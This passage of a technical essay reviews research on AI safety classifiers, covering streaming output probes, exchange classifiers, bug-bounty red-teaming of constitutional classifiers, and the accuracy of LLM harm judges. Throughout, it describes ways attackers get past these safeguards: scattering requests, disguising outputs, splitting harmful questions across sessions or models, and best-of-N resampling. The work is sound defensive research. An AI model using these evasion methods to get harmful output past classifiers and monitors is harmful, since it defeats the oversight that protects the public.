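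An input check and an output check by the same classifier do not fail independently. With TAP, Llama Guard missed 13% of the prompts and 31% of the completions. If these failures were independent, it would have missed both about 4% of the time, but it missed both 8% of the time. This estimate is rough because some figures in the paper's tables contradict each other.

An output classifier that also reads the prompt can have the same weakness as an input classifier. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) trained a classifier to read the prompt and score the answer as the model writes it. When tested on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, it judged both correctly in only 13.9% of pairs. Flipping a coin for each answer would give 25%, while a classifier that ignored the answers would give both the same label and get no pairs right.

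The training examples were again the cause. Of 144,721 unsafe answers, 98% were harmful from the first token, so the classifier could do well in training by judging the prompt. Lenin and colleagues added 106,043 examples designed to correct its mistakes, including many answers that start out safe and turn harmful partway through. They then averaged the weights of the original and retrained classifiers. The average F1 score on six benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false positives fell by 38%. These are the developers' own tests, and none of them used Karne's softened requests. If an exchange classifier still judges mainly by the prompt, a softly worded request could lead it to pass an answer that it would have flagged if it had seen the answer alone.

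## Whether the harm can be seen in the output

A verifier for a chatbot often lacks information it needs to recognize harm, whereas anyone checking whether 17 × 23 = 391 has all three numbers. The verifier may have to judge an answer before the model has finished it, or without the prompt needed to make sense of it. The answer may also be one piece of something the user is assembling from several conversations. In all of these cases, the verifier can correctly interpret the text it has and still miss the harm.

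### Unfinished answers

Chatbots usually show an answer while the model is still writing it, so the output classifier that Sharma and colleagues built has to forecast after each token whether the whole answer will be harmful. Let y be 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if not, and let p_t be the probability of harm that the classifier gives after token t. Training minimizes

λ · L_text + Σ_t loss(y, p_t).

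The loss in the sum is small when p_t is close to y, the label of the whole answer. Every token in a harmful answer therefore gets the harmful label, even if the answer opens with a harmless paragraph on the history of chemistry. L_text, weighted by λ, is the usual penalty for failing to predict the next token, and it helps keep the classifier from fitting its examples too closely.

Sharma and colleagues also tried replacing p_t with the running maximum, the highest probability so far:

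m_t = max(p_1, …, p_t).

This matches how the system works, because it cannot resume an answer after stopping it. Suppose it stops an answer when the probability reaches 0.8. If the probability reaches 0.9 at token 40 and would have fallen to 0.1 by token 60, the fall makes no difference, because the user never receives token 60. Training on the running maximum gave better results, but the classifier then learns only from the highest-scoring token in each example, which can make training difficult. Training therefore started with p_t and shifted gradually to m_t.

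The labels cause another problem. Suppose two answers share a harmless first paragraph, but one then explains how to make a poison and the other how to store pesticides safely. The first is labeled 1 and the second 0, so the classifier minimizes its loss on the shared paragraph by giving it a probability of 0.5. That is a reasonable forecast of whether the answer will become harmful, but a poor reason to stop the text while it is still harmless.

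Cunningham and colleagues changed the training to let such a paragraph score as harmless. Their classifier here is a linear probe, which computes a raw score z from the model's internal activations at each token. The score is positive if the probe leans towards "harmful" and negative if it leans towards "harmless". They first smooth it by averaging over 16 tokens, so that one odd token cannot stop an answer. Then they weight each position's loss by

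w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s / τ),

where z̄_t is the smoothed score and τ, which they set to 1, controls how uneven the weights are. A position that scores −4 gets about 1/3,000 of the weight of one that scores +4. In a harmful answer, the probe can thus call the opening harmless at almost no cost, provided that it calls the later part harmful. In a harmless answer with 100 positions at −4 and a single one at +4, that one position gets 97% of the weight, so training punishes the false alarm heavily. This is appropriate because one false alarm cuts off the rest of the answer.

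The probes were tested on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of successful attacks. Using both worked best, beating the running maximum with or without the gradual shift. With the best probe, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded.

This figure is probably too low, as the paper acknowledges, because it counts an attack as stopped if the probe flags the answer at any point. A flag in the last paragraph of a recipe counts as stopping the attack, even though the user may already have the rest. Smoothing also delays the flag slightly, because the average takes several tokens to rise. The delay hardly matters in a long set of instructions, but it could if the dangerous part is a single name or quantity.

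How early a classifier can recognize harm depends partly on its training. According to *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), monitors trained on complete answers do worse on partial ones. The paper's monitor, trained with labels for individual tokens as well as whole answers, reached a macro F1 score (the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes) above 0.95 after reading the first 18% of an answer on average. It did about as well as when it read the whole answer, but this result depends on where the harm begins. If nearly all the harmful test answers were harmful from the first token, as in HaloGuard 2.0's original training data, the first 18% would usually be enough to detect the harm, and the result would be little evidence of how well the monitor handles answers that turn harmful near the end.

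In *Root Defense Strategies*, Zeng, Shang and colleagues (2025) conclude that models cannot distinguish harmful from harmless tokens in a single step but can do so over several. They trained a simple classifier on the hidden states of five open models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, for 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, then applied it to each of the first few tokens of the models' replies. It classified individual tokens poorly and tended to label tokens from harmful answers as harmless.

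The classifier scored refusals of harmful requests as more harmful than harmful answers, the reverse of what a detector of harmful text should do. The most likely explanation is that the classifier, which was trained on requests, picks up the model's internal signal that a request is harmful, and this signal is stronger when the model is about to refuse. The evidence is also limited, since it comes mostly from visual inspection of plots of hidden states. Zeng and colleagues have a better argument for repeated checks, which is that some replies begin with a refusal and then answer anyway, so a single early check would let them through.

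### Answers that look innocent without their prompt

Sharma and colleagues built a system with an input classifier for the prompt and an output classifier for the answer. They knew that the output classifier would not detect harm in an answer written in a private code, so they trained the input classifier to block prompts that try to set up such a code.

Cunningham and colleagues found two classes of attack that got past both input and output classifiers. Reconstruction attacks scatter pieces of a harmful request through a longer harmless text and have the model join them, so the input classifier has no obviously harmful passage to flag. Obfuscation attacks have the model disguise its answer. A capable classifier can read some disguises, such as standard computer encodings, without seeing the prompt. Other disguises use innocent words whose intended meanings are given only in the prompt.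 Recognizing the harm then requires both the prompt and the answer, but each classifier sees only one of them.

Their exchange classifier scores the prompt first and then, as the model writes, scores each new batch of tokens together with the conversation so far. Cunningham and colleagues reused their input classifier for this without special training. They suggest that it works because a model that reassembles a scattered request often writes something like the ciphers the classifier had already learned to block.

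They then paid people to attack the old and new systems by trying to get answers to eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got more than five of the questions answered in at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives. Both systems used thresholds that refused 0.1% of a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the old system in 695,000 queries and 2 in the new one, the exchange classifier, in 226,000, which is about half as many per query. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and the attackers estimated that these took an average of 27 hours to find. One of the 2 in the exchange classifier also worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

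With only 15 vulnerabilities, the difference could easily be due to luck. At the old system's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four vulnerabilities instead of two. If the systems were equally strong, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer of the 15 about 25% of the time. Even the 25% figure holds only if the vulnerabilities are independent, and they may not be, because one skilled attacker may find several.

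The systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the old classifiers and Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because earlier tests suggested that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. The difference in classifier size is more serious. The exchange classifier is a larger model than the old output classifier, so it needs about 50% more computation, and some of the improvement may come from using a more capable model rather than from giving it the prompt. Comparing an exchange classifier with an output classifier of the same size would have been a cleaner test.

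A later two-stage version of the exchange classifier provides some support. Attackers found 5 serious vulnerabilities in it in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as in the earlier version. Pooling the two versions gives 7 in 795,000, and a result at least that favourable would occur by chance about 8% of the time. But the later version used newer classifiers, and its attackers had different rewards and some different questions.

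Seeing the prompt may also help a classifier clear harmless answers, because an answer that looks alarming alone may be harmless in the context of the question. In their first week on real traffic, the old classifiers refused 0.073% of queries and the exchange classifier refused 0.038%, although here too the larger model could be part of the reason for the difference.

Attackers who disguise a model's answers also make them less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that scatter the request and disguise the output on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Since guessing gets 25%, the first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second about half.

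A disguise that defeats the verifier may therefore leave the attacker with worse instructions. But the large difference between the two attacks suggests that others could worsen the instructions even less. Neither attack used a disguise that depends on the prompt, so the figures don't show how much that kind would worsen them. Swapping a few nouns probably interferes with a model's reasoning less than writing every word in an unusual way.

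### Harm assembled from acceptable answers

Suppose a school lets pupils use a chatbot for help but forbids it to write whole essays. In three separate conversations, a pupil asks for an opening paragraph on the causes of the First World War, two examples with commentary, and a closing paragraph. Each reply is the kind of help the school allows, but pasted together they make a whole essay.

Glukhov and colleagues put this argument in general form in their 2023 paper. A forbidden text w can be written as

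w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ),

where each e is a piece that the provider permits and S is the way of joining them. Any text breaks down into permitted pieces eventually, because a model that could not output single letters would be useless.

Suppose a second pupil asks only for the opening paragraph, to learn how one is written. The completion is identical, so a verifier that reads only the completion has to give both pupils the same verdict. Accepting the paragraph lets the first pupil get an essay, while rejecting it denies the second pupil help that the school allows. Even a verifier with unlimited computing power and perfect accuracy about the text would be wrong about one of them. Reading the prompt as well does not help, because the prompts are identical too. In this respect the argument is stronger than the theorem about invertible transformations, whose limit a filter can avoid by reading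 the prompt.

Glukhov and colleagues also point out a practical limit to the argument, which is that the user has to know S and which pieces to ask for. Someone who can assemble a forbidden text from single letters already has the text. The danger lies between single letters and the whole text, where the pieces contain knowledge the user lacks and joining them is easier than writing the whole. How often that happens varies with the kind of harm, so it has to be measured.

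### Measuring what the pieces give away

One measure comes from Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*. Instead of asking whether any single output is forbidden, they ask how much closer the attacker has come to a forbidden answer. If p₀ is the attacker's confidence in the correct answer before talking to the model and p₁ is the confidence afterwards, the leak is

p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀).

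A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% and a rise from 10% to 90% are both ninefold, so the ratio alone doesn't distinguish them. Multiplying by p₁ gives the larger rise more weight. With natural logarithms, the leak is about 0.02 in the first case and about 2 in the second.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues tested whether an attacker could extract harmful knowledge through innocent-looking questions. They used multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry that stand in for knowledge useful in making weapons, and kept only those that Llama Guard 3 flagged as unsafe. A small open model, used as the attacker, split each question into innocent-looking parts, put them to a larger model with Llama Guard on its inputs and outputs, and used the replies to answer the original question. On biology, with Mistral-7B as the attacker, the average leak was 0.95, compared with 0.43 for PAIR, a standard jailbreak method.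 For a leak of 0.95, an attacker that initially gave the correct answer a 25% probability would have to raise it to about 81%. Llama Guard raised an average of 0.34 flags per attack, compared with 1.15 for PAIR, although an attack typically involved six exchanges.

Splitting the question leaked more in all four comparisons (two attackers and two subjects), but for Mistral on chemistry the difference was well within chance. The test also measures only whether the attacker picks the right option. Building a weapon takes many steps, and being more confident about one fact is a small part of that.

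The same paper proves that limiting the leak also limits what honest users can learn. One defence it analyses sends the model's answer with probability t and an empty reply otherwise. Suppose a single answer could leak at most 1 unit, and the developer will tolerate 0.1 units over ten separate conversations. If the answers leak independently, each may leak 0.01 units on average, so t must be 0.01 and the system must withhold 99% of its answers to such questions. A more general theorem shows that, under any defence that meets this kind of limit, an honest user can learn less the more their question overlaps with the forbidden one.

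The ten conversations are a problem here because the defence keeps no record of what each user has already learned. It has to treat every question as if the same person might ask nine more. A defence that kept such a record could answer the first few questions freely and become strict only later.

### Pieces from more than one model

A record of the user's conversations with a model would not reveal the harm if the user does the harmful part elsewhere. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested this with programs containing a deliberate security flaw. Leading models refused to write them, and several weaker open models were willing but not capable enough. The researchers therefore had a leading model write a secure program and a weaker model edit the flaw into it.

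The experiment covered 300 pairings of a programming task with a flaw. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time, whereas neither exceeded about 3% alone, even when the same model did both steps. Other model combinations gained less. Mixtral, an open model, succeeded 25% of the time alone and 31% with Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 graded all the programs, so the exact rates are uncertain, and all of these models are now old. Today's open models are far more capable, which could make the combination more powerful or make the leading model unnecessary.

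In this experiment, the leading model's output was harmless. A verifier that flagged the secure program would have been wrong, and a full history of the user's requests to that model would have contained only ordinary programming.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, looked for cases where the leading model makes a clear difference. They generated 4,800 questions and kept 50 biology questions that weak models got wrong, safety-trained models refused, and strong models without such safeguards agreed on. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of these correctly when asked directly, and the best jailbreak raised this to 18.7%. It rose to 50.6% when a weak model split the questions up and combined the replies.

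Splitting the questions had little or no advantage over a jailbreak for models that refused less. It also lowered accuracy on harmless questions, which the strong model was willing to answer directly. Because splitting makes answers somewhat worse, it is worth using mainly when the model is good at refusing. Better refusals and filters may therefore push attackers towards the kind of misuse that a verifier checking single answers is least able to recognize.

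### Monitoring a user across conversations

Brown and colleagues also measured how hard the split questions are to detect. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Llama Guard 3's AUC was 0.71 on jailbreak prompts and 0.60 on pieces of split questions. After training on examples of the same attacks, these rose to 0.89 and 0.76.

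They then tried judging users instead of prompts. The simplest monitor reads a user's most recent messages, but an attacker can evade it by sending harmless messages after the suspicious ones. They instead selected the 30 most suspicious prompts from each user's history of up to 400 and asked a language model whether those prompts formed a pattern of misuse. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With the retrained Llama Guard it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the extra context helped mostly when the judge could reason about it. Adding enough harmless queries still caused many more false positives.

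A monitor with an AUC of 0.86 is far from good enough to block people automatically, because attackers are rare. Suppose a much better monitor catches 80% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of other users. If one user in 10,000 is an attacker, it flags 80 attackers and about 10,000 innocent people per million users. Such a monitor is more useful for deciding whose conversations to review more closely.

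Newer models also have this problem. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on two harmful projects, a phishing kit and an incendiary weapon. They divided each project into steps and used the same steps in every condition. On average, attacks succeeded 18.7% of the time when the steps were in one prompt, 26% when they were spread over one conversation, and 37.4% when they were in separate sessions. Refusals made up a smaller share of the failures in separate sessions, which suggests that the models had been using the wider context to recognize the project. But for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, splitting the project up made no meaningful difference. An attack counted as successful if it produced half of the components on a checklist, so the rates overstate how often someone would end up with a finished weapon or kit.

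The proposed monitor records what a user has obtained rather than what the user seems to want. Experts list the components that each kind of attack requires. After each session, the monitor adds any listed components the model produced to a running inventory for that user. It flags the user once the inventory covers a set fraction of any attack's list. Harmless sessions leave the inventory unchanged, so an attacker cannot use them to dilute the record.

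Inventories that can only grow could also be a drawback for honest users. A web developer might produce a login page in March and a program that sends emails in October, and both could appear on the list for phishing. Such coincidences will accumulate over time unless old entries expire. The experts also have to think of the attack in advance, whereas *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) assumes that nobody can list every harmful aim beforehand.

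Isak and Dressman assume that the attacker uses one account, and Brown and colleagues assume that the provider can trace queries to one person, but attackers can open several accounts. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes searching a wider bank of queries for ones that might serve the same purpose, then classifying them together. This depends less on having one complete conversation, but the search has to find the right queries among a great many similar but innocent ones.

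A monitor that sees the whole history may still not recognize the harm that the steps produce together. Isak and Dressman cite MOSAIC-Bench, in which coding models built security flaws into software through a series of harmless-looking tasks. The flaws were in one shared body of code that a reviewer could examine, yet language models reviewing the changes approved about a quarter of the flawed ones. Detection can be easier in one respect with agents, which are models that take actions using tools. The *Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* notes that an agent often does something harmful, such as accessing passwords, several requests before the last piece of the plan arrives. A monitor could catch that action without working out the plan.

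The verifier therefore needs different information in each case. For an unfinished answer, it needs more text, which a developer can provide by holding the answer back, though this makes users wait. For a disguised answer, it needs the prompt, which the developer always has, though the attacker wrote it. For harm assembled from acceptable pieces, it needs the user's history, which requires the provider to store conversations and link them to a person. Even then the history may be incomplete, because some pieces can come from another company's model or from an open model on the user's own computer.

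## How accurately language models judge harm

If harm is easy to recognize, a language model acting as judge should agree with careful human readers about as often as those readers agree with each other. Studies from 2026 report results ranging from 95% agreement to little better than chance. The accuracy of these judges matters for deployed filters, which make much the same judgment, and for the evidence on generators, because researchers mostly rely on judges to count successful jailbreaks. A judge that labels too many answers harmful makes generators look less reliable than they are.

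### Answers written under attack

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the worst results. The researchers put 100 HarmBench requests, either directly or using one of four attacks, to four open models: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen-3-32B. Two of the attacks search for a suffix to add to the request, and one of these uses a judge's scores to guide the search. In PAIR, a second model keeps rewriting the prompt. Best-of-N resends a request up to 10,000 times with small random changes.

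People then rated 6,642 answers from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted answers rated 3 or above as harmful. The paper's introduction gives the total as 6,442, but the two batches of 2,370 and 4,272 answers add up to 6,642. The researchers reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' ratings and agreed with 95% of those ratings on whether the answer was harmful.

They compared these labels with the verdicts of four judges: Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard, JailJudge and the HarmBench classifier. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier had rejected most of one model's harmless reading-comprehension answers. The comparison used 2,746 answers, half of them harmful for every pairing of model and attack, so guessing would score 50%. The paper gives two figures for the judges' average score, 53% and 57%. Changing the threshold for calling an answer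 harmful would not have helped much. On Llama's answers, JailJudge's AUC (0.5 is guessing) ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack.

Combining judges did not solve the problem either, because they tended to make the same mistakes. When the other three judges were all wrong about an answer, the remaining one was right as little as 17% of the time.

### How false positives inflate attack success

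The researchers first screened the answers with another judge, StrongREJECT, and kept only those it flagged as harmful. People then rated 5,205 of these 6,642 answers harmless, so StrongREJECT was right about only 22% of them. (The paper seems to have swapped the two percentages, but its counts and its description of the ratings both support 22%.) Because the researchers left out every answer StrongREJECT passed, the results can't be used to estimate how much harm it missed.

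Best-of-N is especially good at producing false positives. If a judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in N tries is

1 − (1 − f)^N.

If f is 0.1% and N is 10,000, this probability is above 99.99%, so a model that never wrote anything harmful would almost certainly be recorded as broken.

The researchers corrected for this by multiplying each attack's reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that were right. In one comparison, this moved best-of-N from the most successful attack to the least. The correction is crude, because a request with twenty flagged answers is more likely to have produced a truly harmful one than a request with a single flagged answer. The researchers also recommend collecting several flagged answers per request before counting an attack as successful.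 At 22% precision, ten flagged answers would include a harmful one about 92% of the time if the judge's errors were independent, but a judge that misreads one answer to a request may well misread others.

### Why a judge can pass its tests and then fail

Developers usually validate a judge by comparing it with human ratings on a fixed set of answers. Most answers in such a set may be either clear refusals or clear compliance, so a judge can do well by checking whether the model refused. Attacks produce more answers that are neither. The model may agree to help and then change the subject, or write something garbled about a dangerous topic. Such answers aren't refusals but may be harmless, so a judge that learned to equate not refusing with being harmful makes mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also attributes judges' mistakes to differences in style between models and to some kinds of harm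 being harder to judge than others.

The study does not show how much of the failure the attacks caused. Even on direct requests, which no attack had distorted, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged only 45% of Llama's answers and 58% of the larger Gemma's. The screening probably explains much of this low accuracy, because it removed most of the easy cases. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, and the judge correctly labels all 900 that are flat refusals but only 55 of the other 100, which are harder to judge. Its accuracy is 95.5% on all the answers and 55% on the hard ones.

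### Safe refusals marked as dangerous

Some language models have difficulty judging flat refusals. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) asked models for advice on subjects such as health and finance and gave them documents, some of which were misleading. Three general-purpose Qwen2.5 models then judged whether the advice was dangerous, and the researchers compared these verdicts with human labels for 194 answers.

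Their measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is how often two raters agree and p_e is how often they would agree by chance. Two raters who each call a random 95% of answers safe agree 90.5% of the time, but their κ is zero. People rated 15% of the answers dangerous. The table shows how the judges compared.

| Judge's parameters | Answers rated dangerous (%) | False-positive rate (%) | κ with human labels |
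|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 41 | 38 | 0.12 |
| 7 billion | 55 | 50 | 0.14 |
| 14 billion | 32 | 24 | 0.38 |

Two human annotators agreed with a κ of 0.66. The judges' main mistake was to mark an answer as dangerous when the model had described a risk and declined to give the harmful advice. An answer that explains why a dose is unsafe shares many words with one that recommends it, and the smaller judges apparently responded more to an answer's subject than to its advice. The figures imply that only about a fifth of the answers flagged by the 3-billion-parameter judge were dangerous, and about a third of those flagged by the largest. The test cases involved bad advice rather than misuse, so these rates may not apply to a filter for weapons or fraud.

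### Studies that found high agreement

Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, had three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters vote on whether answers to questions about risky uses of technology were harmful. On 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers in each of eight languages, the majority verdict matched human labels about 94% of the time. The judges were larger than the ones Yu and colleagues used, and the questions were not jailbreaks.

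Language models can also accurately judge answers produced under attack. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six evaluation methods on 400 human-labelled answers to jailbreak prompts. The HarmBench classifier was right 88.3% of the time. The other five methods used the same 27-billion-parameter model with different instructions. The best of these, JADES, was right 92.3% of the time. It splits the request into smaller questions and scores how well the answer deals with each. StrongREJECT's instructions, which have the model rate how specific and convincing the answer is, reached 89.5%.

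The HarmBench classifier did well in one study and close to chance in the other, and its size cannot explain the difference. Refusals in Mu's first set explain only part of it. On a second set of 330 answers with no refusals, JADES was still right 95.2% of the time, compared with 78% for calling every attack a failure. Most of the remaining difference comes from the screening in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which selected answers that had already fooled a judge or were really harmful. Mu's results may also be somewhat inflated, since JADES's developers created the first set themselves. Accuracy can be misleading too. Judging with JailbreakBench's instructions, a weaker method, was 85.5% accurate on the second set, but more than a third of the answers counted as successful jailbreaks were failures.

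Studies also differ in what they count as harmful. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) notes that some judges are told only to look for unsafe content, while others must also consider whether the answer is relevant and useful. If a model agrees to write malware but its code does not run, the labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* could count the answer as harmful, because they rated compliance and ignored technical errors. A judge that requires the answer to be useful would call it harmless. This difference could explain some disagreements, but not StrongREJECT's many false positives, since ignoring technical errors should have led the labellers to label more answers harmful.

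High raw agreement with experts can overstate how well a judge distinguishes harmful replies from harmless ones. On mental-health dialogues, an LLM judge in *MHSafeEval* (2026) agreed with two experts 78% to 87% of the time and caught 92% to 95% of the harmful replies, but κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39. These numbers imply that most of the replies were harmful and that the judge wrongly flagged roughly half or more of the harmless ones.

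How consistently language models judge harm also depends on the subject. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, compared six judges and tested whether each gave the same verdict after the answer was translated. The judges were more consistent about violence and crime than about advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most such advice unsafe because it held that a language model should not be giving it, while the other judges mostly rated it safe. This disagreement is about policy, so better reading comprehension would not resolve it.

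### Harm that only an expert can confirm

Most people can tell whether an answer complies with a request, but far fewer can tell whether laboratory instructions would work. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three experts in chemical and biological safety score 50 conversations for how well a model resisted an automated attacker pressing it for help, and 50 answers to technical questions for how much they would help someone do harm. The experts agreed closely, with intraclass correlations (where 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.91 for the conversations and 0.85 for the answers.

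The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, put the items in a similar order to the experts, with rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 with their average scores. But on a 100-point scale, it scored the conversations 23.8 points higher than the experts did and the answers 18.4 points higher. A high score is good for conversations and bad for answers, so the judge was too lenient about whether models had given in and too severe about how dangerous their answers were. It was most lenient on the conversations the experts considered worst, and closest to the experts on the most harmful answers. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and a stronger judge might do better.

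*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges detect incorrect instructions. The test used 154 answers in which models responded to harmful requests with deliberate inaccuracies instead of refusing. Five evaluation methods, all using Google's Gemini 3 Flash, counted between 57% and 96% of these answers as successful jailbreaks. Nobody checked the answers one by one, so some may have been accurate enough to be dangerous.

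Wu and colleagues' own method, SEAV, splits an answer into steps and searches the web for evidence on each one. It then works out which steps must come before others, checks the order, and scores whether someone could follow the procedure. SEAV still counted 42% of the inaccurate answers as successes, but on three of four public benchmarks it rejected 22% to 51% of a sample of answers that earlier labels had counted as successful. Wu and colleagues also rearranged the steps in harmless how-to guides into an order that could not work. StrongREJECT changed its verdict on only 1.5% of the guides it had first counted as successes, compared with 61% for SEAV.

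Mistaking a wrong recipe for a correct one is a minor fault in a filter that blocks both. It matters more when researchers want to know how dangerous a model is, or when developers grade red-teaming answers with a rubric. The more worrying error for a filter is to pass an answer that looks routine to a layperson but contains the detail an attacker was missing. Neither study measures how often judges miss such answers.

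### When harm is rare

As with monitors that judge users, a verifier that checks single exchanges raises mostly false alarms when harm is rare, even if it is accurate. Suppose a provider handles one million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. A verifier with 95% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate catches 95 of them and wrongly flags about 1,000 of the other 999,900. Only about one flag in twelve is correct. In general,

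precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of exchanges that are harmful, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate. On a benchmark where half the items are harmful, the same verifier's precision would be 99.9%, so a benchmark result says little about how many of its flags will be right in use. With the 24% false-positive rate of the best judge that Yu and colleagues tested, there would be about 240,000 false alarms. For half the flags to be correct, the rate would have to be below 0.01%, about a fifth of the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues reported for their system.

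Interrupting one exchange in a thousand may be tolerable if the provider only sends that exchange to a second check or has a weaker model respond.

The same arithmetic applies to the generator's refusals. If 100 in every million requests are harmful, a model that refuses 95% of the harmful requests and 0.1% of the harmless ones turns away about 1,000 harmless requests to stop 95 harmful ones. If training makes it more cautious and it refuses 1% of harmless requests, it turns away about 10,000. The rarity of harm therefore favours neither the generator nor the verifier, and the better system is the one that wrongly blocks fewer harmless exchanges at the same recall. A provider that uses both will block every harmless exchange that either one blocks. If each wrongly blocks 1,000 exchanges, users lose between 1,000 and 2,000 answers, with the fewest lost when both block the same exchanges.

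## What happens when attackers target the classifier

A verifier can do well on ordinary text and still fail against an attacker who studies its mistakes. The fine-tuned generators in the Purple Problem failed in the same way. Anthropic has paid people to try to break its classifiers, and government testers have attacked them too.

### From written rules to a trained classifier

Sharma and colleagues base their classifiers on written rules, which they call a constitution. For chemical weapons, the constitution forbids topics such as acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals and permits topics such as high-school chemistry. A helpful-only model, which has not been trained to refuse, writes requests in every category and both harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers then translate and paraphrase these examples and wrap them in known jailbreak techniques, so that the classifier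 learns to recognize the same content in many forms. They also have a model invent new attacks, and they add harmless text from contractors to limit false positives.

### Paying people to break the prototype

The first test was a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants and estimate that 183 actively participated. Participants had to find one jailbreak that would get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by an input and an output classifier, to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A report could earn up to $15,000. Participants knew how the system was built, and for most of the programme they could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed. The headline figure of over 3,000 hours of participants' work is conservative, since the average estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90%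 confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. That estimate relies partly on hours that participants reported themselves.

The researchers used rubric grading to decide whether an attack had worked. They had a helpful-only model answer each question, then had a model list the key facts in those answers. A grader gave a new answer one point for each listed fact it contained. If the helpful-only answers averaged ten points, an answer with five or more counted as a success. This method avoids counting every non-refusal as harmful, but it gives points for mentioning the right facts even if no one could follow the answer.

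None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. Nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no report succeeded on more than five, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, a rate no commercial provider could accept. So the result shows how well classifiers can resist attacks when their developers hardly care about false positives.

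The best attacks mostly reworded the questions to seem innocent or drew very long answers that gained points through volume. Sharma and colleagues regard both as ways of exploiting the grading, because many high-scoring answers were much less useful than an unguarded model's. I expect this is only part of the explanation for the rewordings. Karne found that softer wording gets past both models and input classifiers, and an attacker who obtains the technical details still has them, however mild the question was.

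Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions that a bug bounty on the first-generation classifiers found one universal jailbreak, apparently in a later round than the one described in the first-generation paper.

### Fewer refusals, but no paid attackers

Sharma and colleagues then expanded the list of permitted content and trained smaller classifiers, based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. This version blocked over 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. The 5,681 attempts targeted ten questions about chemical weapons, and the researchers kept only prompts that worked on a helpful-only model. They also made it easier for an attack to count as successful than in the bounty. An answer had to cover only a quarter of the topics in the helpful-only answers, as long as at least two were harmful.

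Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which is about 19 extra refusals. The increase was larger for chemistry questions, so it affects chemistry students more than most users.

Some of the attempts were designed to get past classifiers, but nobody was paid to adapt to this system. The researchers also used their jailbreak dataset to choose the classifiers' thresholds, although with only two thresholds to set, this probably inflated the result very little. The 2025 paper thus describes one system that people attacked for thousands of hours and another that refused few harmless requests, but no single system that passed both tests.

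### Screening everything cheaply

Cunningham and colleagues came closer to passing both with a cascade, in which a better classifier checks whatever their low-compute screening classifier flags. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computation but does not cause a refusal, so the first classifier can be set to flag more readily.

Suppose the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange. In the first cascade, the screening classifier was about a third of the size, so it used about 0.33 units. It passed on roughly a tenth of the traffic, which added 0.1. The total was about 0.43 units, more than three quarters of it for screening.

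The production system instead screens with a linear probe on the generator's own activations. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for an open model with 27 billion parameters, such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. Screening therefore adds almost no computation. The probe forwarded 5.5% of traffic, so the total falls to about 0.055 units, an eighth of the earlier figure. According to Anthropic, the whole system uses roughly 1% of the computation needed to run the model.

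For an exchange that the probe passes on, the system combines both raw scores:

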